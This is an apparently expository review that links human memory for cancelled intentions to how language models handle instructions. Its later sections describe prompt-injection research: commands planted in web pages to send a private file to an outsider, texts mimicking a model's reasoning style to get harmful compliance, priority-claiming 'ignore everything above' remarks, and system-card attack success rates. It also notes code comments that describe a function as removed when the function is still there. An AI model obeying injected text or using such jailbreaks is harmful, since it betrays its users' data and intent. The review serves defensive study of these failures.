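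These results also count against continued monitoring. People do the ongoing task more slowly while they search for cues. In the first block, the group with inconspicuous cues took 1,100 ms per string, compared with 927 ms for a control group that never had the Q instruction. In the second block, the three groups no longer differed reliably. So people seem to have stopped searching, but many still pressed Q. The group that had searched hardest beforehand also made fewer errors.

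Scullin and Bugg reached the same conclusion by looking at the 20 strings just before an early old cue. People who later made an error on the cue had been no slower on these strings than people who did not. When the old cue came near the end of the block, those who made an error had been much slower beforehand. Scullin and Bugg did not measure tiredness separately, but they attribute this slowing to it because the same people had not been slow at the start of the block. Monitoring can still contribute, since Möschl and colleagues report that old cues interfere more when people have a new set of cues to look out for.

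The evidence on age and attention favours failed inhibition. According to Möschl and colleagues, commission errors seem to be more common in older adults, in people with weaker control over their responses, and when people have to divide their attention in the second block. Many researchers therefore combine two of the explanations, proposing that the cue brings back the response and that an error follows if the person does not stop it. However, people made no fewer errors when researchers gave them extra time to suppress a cancelled response, which does not fit this account well.

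Guo, Gan and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of the instruction and the demands of the ongoing task in *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors*. Half of their 58 students learned the instruction in the form "if you see this letter, then press the space bar", which is meant to link the response more firmly to the cue. This wording led to more commission errors when the ongoing task was easy, as spontaneous retrieval predicts, but not when it was hard. The hard task may have weakened the link, or it may have left everyone with too little attention to hold the response back, so this result does not favour either explanation. Students also responded more slowly to old cues than to other letters, but the study had no control cues, so some of the slowing may have occurred because the old cues were rare.

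Most of these studies last less than an hour, and little is known about longer periods. Over a few minutes, completed intentions do not seem to fade with time alone. Möschl and colleagues find that the effects of these intentions shrink as people repeatedly encounter the old cue and respond to it in the new way. Scullin and Bugg mention an earlier experiment in which commission errors disappeared when the cues were inconspicuous and the ongoing task had changed. Bugg (2016) notes that a "forgotten" intention is not necessarily lost for good and may return in a particular setting or in response to a particular cue.

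### A model of cancellation

*Automaticity and Control in Prospective Memory* (Gilbert, Hadjipavlou and Raoelison, 2013) presents a computer model that shows how an old response can return without any monitoring. In its ongoing task, the model receives a capital and a small letter side by side and presses left or right, depending on where the capital is. It can also learn to press a middle key for one pair, such as "A a".

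The model consists of simple units, each with a level of activation, joined by connections of different strengths. In each cycle of the calculation, a unit receives

input = sum of (activation of each sending unit × strength of its connection) + a fixed bias

Two units represent the letters on the screen. They activate the left or right key directly and also send activation to a *detector*, which activates the middle key. The keys suppress one another, and the model responds once one key is sufficiently more active than the others. Its reaction time is the number of cycles this takes. A monitoring unit can give the detector extra input to represent a deliberate search for the cue.

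To learn the instruction, the model sets the strength of each connection between a letter and the detector to the product of their activations. For "A a", each connection gets a strength of 1 × 1 = 1, ignoring the random noise that the researchers added. When "A a" appears again, the detector receives 1 + 1 = 2. It receives only 1 from "A b", which shares just the capital letter. The detector's bias is negative, so weak input has little effect.

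Gilbert and colleagues then simulated the end of the task by switching off monitoring and leaving the connections unchanged. The model pressed the middle key on 9.4% of trials with the old cue, compared with 0.1% for other pairs. When it correctly pressed left or right for the old cue, it took 55.8 cycles instead of 53.1.

Next they halved the strength of the connections, so the old cue now gave the detector 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as much as "A b" had given it before. Commission errors fell by 98%, to 0.2%. Responses to the old cue still took 54.7 cycles, against 53.0 for other pairs, so the slowing fell by only a little more than a third, from 2.7 cycles to 1.7. The middle key almost never won the competition any more, but it still delayed the winning key. If people work in a similar way, someone who makes no commission errors may still be influenced by the old instruction.

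The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that people use it. Gilbert and colleagues set its parameters by hand, and they chose the reduction by half to represent fading memory without measuring how much memory fades. The 9.4% is a share of trials, so it can't be compared with the shares of people in the experiments above. The model also lacks a separate process for holding back a response, which it would probably need to explain the effects of age and divided attention.

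The model also cannot explain why people drop an instruction more easily after performing it. It learns its connections once, when it receives the instruction. If each press of the middle key strengthened them further, the model would make more commission errors after practice, but Bugg and Scullin found that people made fewer. To reproduce this result, the model would need something like the "stop" they propose, which blocks a connection without weakening it.

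## Why do language models obey commands in text they were only asked to process?

In the experiments above, an experimenter gave people the interfering instruction, and most of them expected to carry it out. A language model can act on an instruction that nobody gave it, just because the words appear in a document. The most likely explanation is that the model has to infer from the text which words are instructions for it. Developers label each message with its source, but the wording of a passage, its position and what it asks for often affect the model's behaviour more than the label does.

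### Harmless remarks in ordinary documents

In DistractionIF, a test by Su and colleagues, each item pairs a main task, such as translating or polishing a text, with a document that contains three distractor instructions. The researchers drew these at random from more than 40 kinds, including requests for a certain format, length, language or tone. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then worked them into the document as side remarks, to-do notes or leftovers from a web page. In one item, a model asked to continue a story about a lighthouse keeper fails if it obeys a note in the middle of the story that limits the output to ten tokens "for mobile view".

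Another model, GPT-4o, judges each answer on five criteria (one for the task, one for each of the three remarks and one for the format). The researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several models. An answer must meet all five criteria, so a model that always did the main task properly and ignored each remark 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61% of the items.

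Su and colleagues found the clearest pattern in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba that differ in their number of *parameters*, the values adjusted during training. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning first, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 65.97% of the items, and the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. If the stray remarks caused all the failures and acted independently, the chance of ignoring any one remark was about 87% for the smallest model and about 72% for the largest.

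This is surprising because larger models are usually better at following instructions. Su and colleagues suggest that a small model treats everything in the document as text to translate, while a larger one over-interprets the document by separating a main text from notes about it, then acting on the notes.

Su and colleagues report no results for the same documents without the remarks, so part of the decline in scores may have another cause. For example, larger models may write more numbered lists by default. Some of the remarks also falsely claim to have the highest priority or demand that the model ignore everything above. These resemble injected instructions more than a colleague's note, but the overall score combines them with remarks that could be innocent leftovers.

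Reasoning before answering lowered the pass rate in the dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token and have up to about 32 billion of them. Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws more attention to the remarks. However, reasoning raised the pass rate in the family's three *mixture of experts* models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The smallest of these has 30 billion parameters in total, about as many as the largest dense model, so total size alone does not explain the difference. Su and colleagues had no dense models as large as the other two, so they could not fully separate the effect of design from that of size.

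### Does the correct answer lose its lead in larger models?

To explain the decline, Su and colleagues measured how probable each model finds a correct answer and a distracted one. They used *perplexity*, which for an answer of N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log P(token | all earlier text) )

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the answer more probable. The researchers then calculated

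ratio = PPL of the distracted answer / PPL of the correct answer

A high ratio means that the model finds the distracted answer much less natural than the correct one.

| Parameters | PPL, correct answers | PPL, distracted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4 billion | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8 billion | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
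| 14 billion | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32 billion | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

The ratio falls as models get larger, except for a rise at 1.7 billion parameters. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models distinguish less sharply between doing the task and following the remarks.

However, the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model. The researchers took the 131 items on which it had failed every criterion and measured the probability that smaller Qwen3 models assigned to its answers. Models in one family share much of their training, and a 32-billion-parameter model probably writes more like the largest one than a 0.6-billion-parameter model does. If so, the 32-billion-parameter model would assign a higher probability to the largest model's answers whether or not they followed a stray remark. The correct answers came from Gemini 3 Pro, which belongs to another family, so they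 had no such advantage. A fairer test would take the correct and the distracted answers from one model, preferably unrelated to Qwen3.

The ratio would also fall if larger models predicted all text better. From the smallest model to the 32-billion-parameter one, the logarithm of the perplexity of correct answers fell by 37%. If the logarithm for distracted answers had fallen by the same percentage, the ratio would have dropped from 2.24 to about 1.66. General improvement could therefore account for more than half of the decline, and family resemblance, over-interpretation or both could account for the remaining drop from 1.66 to 1.30.

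The ratio also doesn't show how often a model will be distracted. At a ratio of 1.45, the 8-billion-parameter model is about 10³² times as likely to produce one particular correct answer of 200 tokens as one particular distracted answer of the same length. Yet it failed 46% of the items in which the task and the document were in one message. This is possible because there are countless ways to write a distracted answer, and the failure rate depends on their combined probability.

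Su and colleagues also tried to train the problem away in the 8-billion-parameter model. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score was the share of the five criteria that an answer met. All 2,000 training items had the task and the document in a single message, but the model improved in the other arrangements too:

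| Arrangement | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and document in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Document in an earlier message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Task in the system message | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The model's scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly, so it had not learned to ignore instructions altogether. As the researchers predicted, the perplexity ratio also rose, from 1.45 to 1.51. Family resemblance cannot explain this rise, because the researchers compared the same model on the same answers before and after training. The ratio was still far below the 4-billion-parameter model's 1.81. It may be related to distraction, but there is only weak evidence that it causes the decline in larger models.

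The decline does not hold for all large models either. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, in part by placing an unauthorised instruction in an email, web page or other content that a tool returned. The largest Qwen3 model resisted only 5.4% of these instructions, which agrees with its poor result in DistractionIF. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's most capable models when it came out in February 2026, resisted all of them. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, but a model this capable is certainly not small. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter more than its size.

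### The instruction hierarchy

The main method developers use to control which instructions a model follows is the *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources by authority. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on such a ranking in 2024. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for this kind of training, the order is system, developer, user, tool. The rule for applying it starts with all possible replies and narrows them down one rank at a time:

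F(k) = the replies in F(k−1) that also comply with instruction k, if there are any; otherwise F(k−1)

For example, a developer tells a shop's AI assistant never to reveal wholesale prices, and a user asks for a table of products with both retail and wholesale prices. The model can't fully meet the request without breaking the developer's rule, so it leaves out the wholesale prices and can still supply the rest of the table.

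The dataset for training models on this rule pairs each high-ranking instruction with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. A model then writes lower-ranking messages intended to make another model break the instruction. The program can check the replies whatever those messages say.

A rule that ranks instructions settles conflicts between them, but a stray remark often conflicts with nothing. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of a memo that contains the words "output as JSON". If those words count as a low-ranking instruction, the model should obey them under the rule, because it can return the French translation in JSON without breaking any higher-ranking instruction. The model therefore also needs the principle in OpenAI's *Model Spec* that quoted text and tool output have no authority of their own. McCauley and colleagues similarly count it as a failure when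 a model follows an unauthorised instruction, even if it could still complete the user's task. Researchers call this the *separation of instructions from data*.

### How much do role labels matter?

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the system message over the user when the two conflict. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 tasks with six pairs of conflicting rules and put each rule in the system message in turn, which made 1,200 cases. When given only one rule, the six models, all from 2024, followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system message's rule and not the user's in 10% to 46% of cases on average, depending on the model.

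Some of the remaining replies followed neither the user's rule nor the other one. Whichever rule had the higher rank, all the models tended to write in lower case rather than capitals and to write more than ten sentences.

Models followed a priority more often when it was stated in words than when only the role label indicated it. When Geng and colleagues named the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in the user's message which one had priority, the models obeyed that rule in 52% to 81% of simple cases. When the rule's place in the system message was the only sign of its priority, they obeyed it in 7% to 47%. Describing the general ranking seems to help less, since it leaves the model more to work out than a statement about two particular rules. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped models little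 in an earlier benchmark called IHEval.

Newer models follow the system message more reliably. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed it over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time. The two studies used different rules and scoring, so the difference between their results is not an exact measure of progress.

A system message has a different role from a user's message, but it also comes first and usually reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these features by keeping the words of each instruction the same and changing only how the model received them. In one case, instructions from five sources each require a different style for the names in a data file. The study covers 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters and almost 1.9 million replies.

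The position of two conflicting instructions had a large effect on which one models followed. When both were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first in only 23% to 63% of such replies, and Qwen3 models mostly followed the later message. So a user who pastes a document below a request may get some protection from commands in the document through the order alone, but may lose it if the document arrives in a later message.

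Putting a text in the system role does not reliably give it more authority, though developers intend it to. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a file, Laddha and colleagues put a policy at the start of the conversation, either in a real system message or in a user's message. The wording was identical, including a heading that identified the text as the operator's policy. When instructions conflicted, every model followed the policy less often if it was in the system message, by between 6 and 49 percentage points. The study does not establish why. OpenAI's two open models, which the company trained to respect the hierarchy, still followed the system-message policy in most conflicts when they took an action, but the Qwen models usually did not.

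Laddha and colleagues also searched the replies for phrases indicating that the instructions conflicted. They found such phrases in at most 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, so a user who sees only the reply will often not know about the conflict.

### What the model registers about the source

A model that obeys a command in a web page may have correctly identified the text as coming from a tool and followed it anyway, or it may have processed the text as if the user had written it, which is an example of *role confusion*. The model's behaviour looks the same in both cases, so *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activity.

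As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. Ye and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes such a list and estimates which role the token has. If they had used ordinary conversations for this, the probe could have learned that questions come from users and long deliberations from the model's reasoning. Instead, they took passages of web text and put each one into all five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were identical, the probe could tell the roles apart only by the trace that the label leaves in the model's activity. For a token with activity h, the degree to which the model registers it as the user's is then

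user score = P(role = user | h)

The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening, where it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% after they removed all the labels. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's text, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the passage determined the probe's output, even though the probe had learned to detect only labels.

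The same result held in 200 conversations in each of four models. When user-written text carried the tool label, its average user score was still between 76% and 88%, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. The system score of system text fell as the text went on, and adding system labels did not raise it. This may help explain why models follow long system messages less reliably.

To see whether the scores predict behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked a model to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outsider. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the surrounding text varied in how strongly it suggested that the command came from the user. The researchers measured the user score of the command alone, before the model replied. The model sent the file in 2% of attempts where the score was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

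A second experiment used texts that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning to get it to comply with harmful requests. These texts succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after another model rephrased them to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument the same. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones.

These results are good evidence that wording can make a model treat text as though it came from a more trusted source, but weaker evidence that the internal signal causes the model to comply. Text that presents a command as the user's might raise the user score and separately make the model more likely to comply. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that the score still predicted success among attempts that claimed the same source. A more direct test would change the internal signal while leaving the text unchanged.

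The probe may also miss a separate record of the label elsewhere in the model. Because it was trained on web text in a neutral style, it could have learned to use a signal that labels and style both affect. A probe trained on text whose style and label disagree could be used to look for a separate record. If there is one, the model makes too little use of it, and developers might fix that without changing how the model represents sources. Ye and colleagues used the probe only on four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so its results do not show how commercial models register the source of a text. The texts that imitated reasoning did work on commercial models, succeeding more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and between 17% and 52% of the time on its GPT-5 models.

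Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injected instructions mostly by recognising familiar attacks and seldom by identifying where the text came from. The results of McCauley and colleagues fit this view. On average, models resisted 80.3% of injected instructions to disclose information but only 49.8% of those to change the format of the reply. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time, but switched to another language more than half the time when a web page or email contained an instruction to do so. All these instructions came from the same kind of source, so a model that relied on the source alone should have resisted them about equally. A request to leak data looks suspicious wherever it appears, unlike a request for capital letters. A harmless instruction might also be a reasonable clue to what the user wants, so following it would be less clearly a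 mistake.

Role confusion may also partly explain why stray remarks in documents influence models. A manager's request for a numbered list is worded much like a user's request to a chatbot, and, as with the pasted memo, there may be no label to separate the two. But labels helped only modestly in DistractionIF. Before its extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed 54% of items when everything was in one message and 60% when the task was in the system message and the document was in the user message. Some of the influence may not depend on the source of the text, since models tend to give higher probability to words that have already appeared in their context.

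### Training with distractor instructions

If models rely on wording because ordinary training gives them little reason to rely on anything else, developers could train them on examples in which wording is misleading. Shbita, Hind and colleagues trained two small models this way at IBM, with 3 and 8 billion parameters (*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, 2026).

In their system, software puts each instruction and each piece of data into its own block with an identifier. A separate block then specifies which instruction to carry out and on which data. In the memo case, it would specify the translation request as the instruction and the whole memo, including "Output as JSON", as the data. The blocks are separated by special tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, so a document cannot contain a fake separator.

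The markers have no effect until a model learns what they mean, so Shbita and colleagues trained the models on 4.4 million examples in this format. Some contained up to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, none of which changed the correct answer. A model that followed whichever instruction came first or sounded most like a command would often be wrong. Another 130,000 examples had an instruction injected into the data. Several rounds of reinforcement learning followed, and then a final round with about 1,000 pairs of better and worse responses to injected instructions.

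The researchers compared these models with versions that they had trained on ordinary chat labels:

| Test | 3 billion: ordinary | 3 billion: new format | 8 billion: ordinary | 8 billion: new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions injected into a text | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Obeyed instructions injected into a tool's output | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Resisted IBM's own injection attacks | 2.8% | 84.6% | 0.7% | 79.8% |
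| Resisted harmful requests in the user's message | 17.6% | 37.1% | 9.2% | 32.7% |

Lower figures are better in the first two rows, and higher figures are better in the last two. The improvement against injected instructions is very large, but it is smaller in IBM's own tests, where 15% to 20% of attacks still succeeded, than on the two published benchmarks. Good results on known attacks can therefore overstate how well a model resists others. The format helps least when the harmful request comes from the user, because the request is then an instruction that the model is supposed to follow.

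Training in the new format lowered the larger model's average score across six areas, including mathematics and programming, from 74.2 to 72.8. Most of the loss was in mathematics. The smaller model's average did not change. The comparison does not show how much the markers, the distractor instructions and the examples of injection each contributed to the improvement.

Shbita and colleagues also looked at the models' attention weights. For prompts with several instructions, they calculated

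instruction focus = attention to the named instruction / attention to all instructions

At layer 28 of the 3-billion-parameter model, the focus averaged 87% after training in the new format, compared with 38% in the ordinary version. The irrelevant instructions and data together received 6% of the attention, compared with 35%. The two versions hardly differed in the early layers, so the trained model seems to process the whole context first and focus on the named instruction later, rather than filter out the irrelevant instructions at the start.

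The comparison exaggerates the difference because both versions received prompts in the new format, but the ordinary version had never learned what the markers meant, so it had little basis for favouring one instruction over the other. The researchers also acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a reply. These figures therefore show that training changed the model's attention, but not that this change made the model safer.

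### What developers report about their own models

The companies that build the strongest models publish *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and safety test results. The cards for 2026 models include tests of injected instructions, and the results depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts.

VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts to inject commands succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

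If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts, since 1 − 0.822⁸ = 0.79. It took 200, which suggests that the chance varies widely between cases, with some attacks working quickly and others hardly ever. The single-attempt rate applies to a trap that a model encounters once, while the rate after 200 attempts matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

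The same model resisted every injected instruction in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. Those tests used instructions built from fixed templates and covered other settings, so a perfect score there did not guarantee that the model would resist injected instructions on a graphical interface.

OpenAI's figures also depend on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which an automated system at OpenAI generated and sent through the chat. The failure rate was higher when attacks came through tools and outside content, the route that injected instructions take.

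Later models appear to resist injected instructions better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks so far on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company.

All these figures concern attacks, but a model that resists attacks well can still follow harmless instructions in the text it processes. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT-5.4 resisted every injected instruction to disclose information but followed about one in eight injected ones to change the format or language of its reply.

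## Do withdrawn instructions go on shaping what a model does?

Small language models sometimes keep following an instruction after the user has withdrawn it. Stronger models rarely do so in simple tests, but changes of plan can still lower their accuracy. They also often mention a withdrawn item in text meant for someone else.

### Cancelled demands in programming tasks

Zhu measured relapse with 67 short Python tasks. In each scripted conversation, the user asks for a program and then sends two, five or eight messages that each demand an extra helper function with a particular name, such as `sanitize_args`. Later the user cancels the second demand by name and asks the model to keep the program lean. The model then writes a single program, and software checks whether it defines the cancelled function. The function may be empty and do nothing for the task, so the cancelled demand is the model's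 only reason to include it.

Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, relapsed at these rates:

| Demands for extra functions | Cancelled straight after the demands | Cancelled after some unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

The increase may occur because the model confuses the cancelled demand with similar ones still in force. The longest scripts have seven of these and the shortest have only one. The increase does not come from having more chances to follow a cancelled demand, since the user cancels only one however many there are. Zhu could test the confusion explanation by keeping the number of similar demands fixed and adding requirements of other kinds.

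Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and another company's Kimi-K2.7-Code, did not relapse in 600 and 594 programs respectively. Their true relapse rates under these conditions are probably below about 0.5%.

Qwen3-8B relapsed 23.3% of the time when it had to write the program right after the user cancelled the old demand. Zhu then added up to eight turns of unrelated messages after the cancellation, and the rate changed by less than 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. So over this distance, the model does not seem to gradually lose track of the cancellation, and the old demand's influence does not seem to wear off.

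Some programs still define a function that the model's comments describe as removed, and these comments can mislead people. A person who checked 182 programs without knowing how the software had classified them missed four relapses, all in programs with such comments.

The scripts in this experiment contain only the user's messages, so the model had read the demand but never carried it out, unlike the assistant in the `audit_log` example. Copying its own earlier code therefore cannot explain the relapses. In this respect, the model is more like the people who never pressed Q before the experimenters cancelled that task than like those who had practised it. Zhu assumes the model would have complied before the cancellation, because it nearly always defined the extra functions that were still required.

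These results come from one kind of task, from scripts in Chinese and from the only one of three models that relapsed. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, found the same problem in English conversations of four to eight turns, in which users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules such as "write in capitals" or "use no commas". The model replied at every turn, so it could follow a rule before the user withdrew it. They counted only rules that a model would rarely satisfy by chance. In their main test, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B still followed 13% of the withdrawn rules, and Qwen2.5-7B followed 23%. Relapse therefore also occurs outside code, in English and in models other than Zhu's, though all three models that relapsed are small.

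### Live instructions lose force

Models also make the opposite mistake and stop following instructions that still apply. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, Llama followed 88.7% of the rules still in force in its first reply but only 65.3% in its eighth. Its relapse rate stayed between 9% and 13% at every turn after a change.

If all instructions lost influence with distance, both figures should have fallen. But the comparison is imperfect because users kept withdrawing rules during the conversation. Some of the withdrawn rules at the eighth turn were recent, so an average over old and new ones could stay flat even if the influence of each rule faded. Zhu's experiment avoids this problem by following the same cancelled demand over different distances, and the demand's influence did not fade there either.

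Models make both kinds of mistake in long conversations where instructions change many times. Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues (2025), in *From Tools to Teammates*, wrote scripts in which a mentor trains a new employee over as many as 100 sessions. The mentor mixes coding rules with office talk and sometimes updates a rule, for example from "start function names with g_" to "start function names with h_". A model then reads all the sessions and has to write code that follows the latest rules, without being reminded of them.

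GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, followed about 90% of rules when it received each one alone, but only 30% when the history contained more than 15 sessions. In one case, the mentor first wanted variable names to end in "_n" and later in "_z". GPT-4o wrote `left_chx_n`, which kept the old ending and included "chx", a string the mentor wanted only in attribute names.

Accuracy fell as the number of updates to a rule rose. This does not show how often the models went back to a withdrawn rule, because a name with neither the old ending nor the current one also counts as a mistake. Histories with many updates were also much longer, but the office talk in them was probably not the main difficulty. Another model, Command R+, did almost as badly when it received only the rules and their updates. The models seem to have had trouble working out the current rule from a series of changes.

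### Reminders, replacements and rewriting

Zhu compared several ways of preventing relapse in Qwen3-8B:

| What the model received | Relapse |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note about numbering documents | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a reminder that the user had revoked the demand | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a note with a replacement instruction | 4.7% |
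| A rewritten specification without the old demand | 0% |

The one-sentence reminder lowered the relapse rate by about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 9. This evidence is fairly weak, because the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold under a stricter statistical test. The irrelevant note had no detectable effect, so the benefit probably came from the reminder's content.

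According to the replacement note, the model no longer needed the function, should keep the program lean and should define no helper functions except those still required. Zhu calls this a positive replacement, but it also contains a broad prohibition. The lower rate could come from the new goal or from the ban on all unnecessary helper functions.

Software rewrites the specification by keeping a list of the user's demands, deleting any that the user cancels and sending the model one new message with the rest. Zhu found no relapse in 378 programs written this way, or in 2,968 programs from another experiment. The model never saw the old demand, so this result does not show that it can disregard one, but it gives an approximate baseline for the influence formula. The model practically never defines the function unless the conversation mentions it, so almost all of the 13.5% is the conversation's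 influence. Some of that influence may come from the cancellation, which names the function again.

With rewriting, 6% of the programs failed to parse as Python, compared with 0.2% without it. The model also met slightly fewer of the requirements still in force and used about 50% more tokens per completed task. Even if every program that failed to parse counted as a relapse, the model would still have relapsed less often than it did with the conversation alone.

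Checking the finished program worked nearly as well. In a separate experiment, Zhu's software listed the requirements that the model's program violated and let the model try again. The relapse rate was 2.5% when the checks covered the cancelled demand and 25% when they did not. So Qwen3-8B can usually leave the function out once the software points it out.

Varshney and Yadav found that mentioning a withdrawn rule can also make a model more likely to follow it. They gave Llama a summary of the rules still in force, followed by the withdrawn ones under the heading "do not follow". Relapse rose to 38%, from 13% with no summary. When the summary listed only the rules still in force, relapse was 15%.

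Zhu's reminder also named the cancelled function but made relapse less likely, so naming an old instruction is not always harmful. The reminder was one sentence about one demand, whereas the summary could list several withdrawn rules in the same format as the current ones. The experiments also used different models and tasks, and neither shows which difference mattered. It is also unclear why a list of current rules removed relapse in one experiment but not in the other, though the two methods may have left different amounts of the old conversation for the model to read.

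### Knowing that a rule no longer applies

A model might go back to following a withdrawn rule because it has lost track of the withdrawal. Varshney and Yadav tested this by training Llama to list the live and withdrawn rules before each reply. Without training, asking for such a list had made things worse, because the lists were almost never correct. After training, the list was exactly right in 92% of turns in a test with familiar kinds of rules. But the model followed 26% of the withdrawn rules in that test, up from 11%, and sometimes obeyed a rule in the same reply that listed it as withdrawn.

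They then showed the model pairs of its own replies, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that handled all the rules correctly, and trained it to prefer the second. After this short extra training, relapse in the same test fell to 4%. Training on pairs that concerned only rules still in force raised it to 31%. Training on the original pairs with half the labels swapped changed relapse little, so the improvement depended on which reply the training favoured.

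Training a model to follow live instructions can therefore strengthen withdrawn ones too, unless the training also penalises relapse. This may not hold for every model, since the training with lists left relapse almost unchanged in Qwen2.5-7B, at 22% compared with 23%. The extra training that produced the improvement also lowered Llama's score on a general test of following instructions from 72.5% to 66%, perhaps because it covered only a few kinds of formatting rules.

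### Changed requirements in stronger models

Defining an empty function is easy to avoid, so the stronger models' perfect record in Zhu's experiment may not carry over to harder tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and the use of software tools. A user reveals each task over several messages. In one example, the user wants to buy four bags, suggests changing this to two and then either accepts or rejects the change. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, gave the following results on average:

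| What happens in the conversation | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 55.4% |
| The user asks two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

When a change was accepted, the old requirement stayed in the context, but this lowered performance by only about one percentage point more than clarifying questions did. Most of the loss may therefore come from any interruption. Rejected proposals lowered performance more, although they never took effect, so mentioning a requirement can apparently be enough to make the answer worse.

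Chen and colleagues also looked at tasks that a model solved without interruption but failed after a change. After a rejection, the wrong answer contained the rejected proposal in 60% of these cases, and after an acceptance, it contained the old requirement in 31%. This fits their explanation that models treat things the user has mentioned as still in effect. But a wrong answer can contain an old number for other reasons, and without knowing how often that happens, we cannot tell how many errors the old content caused.

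The effect varied between models. Across all four kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 61% correctly without interruption, 62% after an accepted change and 58% after a rejected one. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 63% without interruption to 60% after an accepted change and 54% after a rejected one. Repeated changes of mind were more harmful. In four models tested on longer conversations, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification.

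Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that another strong model, GPT-5.5, lost little accuracy when users replaced details of a task. When users revised two details, its accuracy fell from 99% to 97% on mathematics problems and from 80% to 77% on database queries. When users switched twice from one task to a related one, it fell to 87.5% and 65%. After a switch, some details from the earlier task still apply and others do not, so the model can fail by keeping too much or too little. Restating everything the user currently wanted raised accuracy on the database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% that GPT-5.5 reached when the whole task came in one message.

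Coding agents, which can read and edit whole software projects, perform no worse on average when a user has replaced or cancelled an earlier requirement. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 combinations of models and agent software the same final requirements, either directly or through changes to earlier ones. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when they received the requirements directly, 81% after the user replaced an old requirement and 80% after the user cancelled a temporary one.

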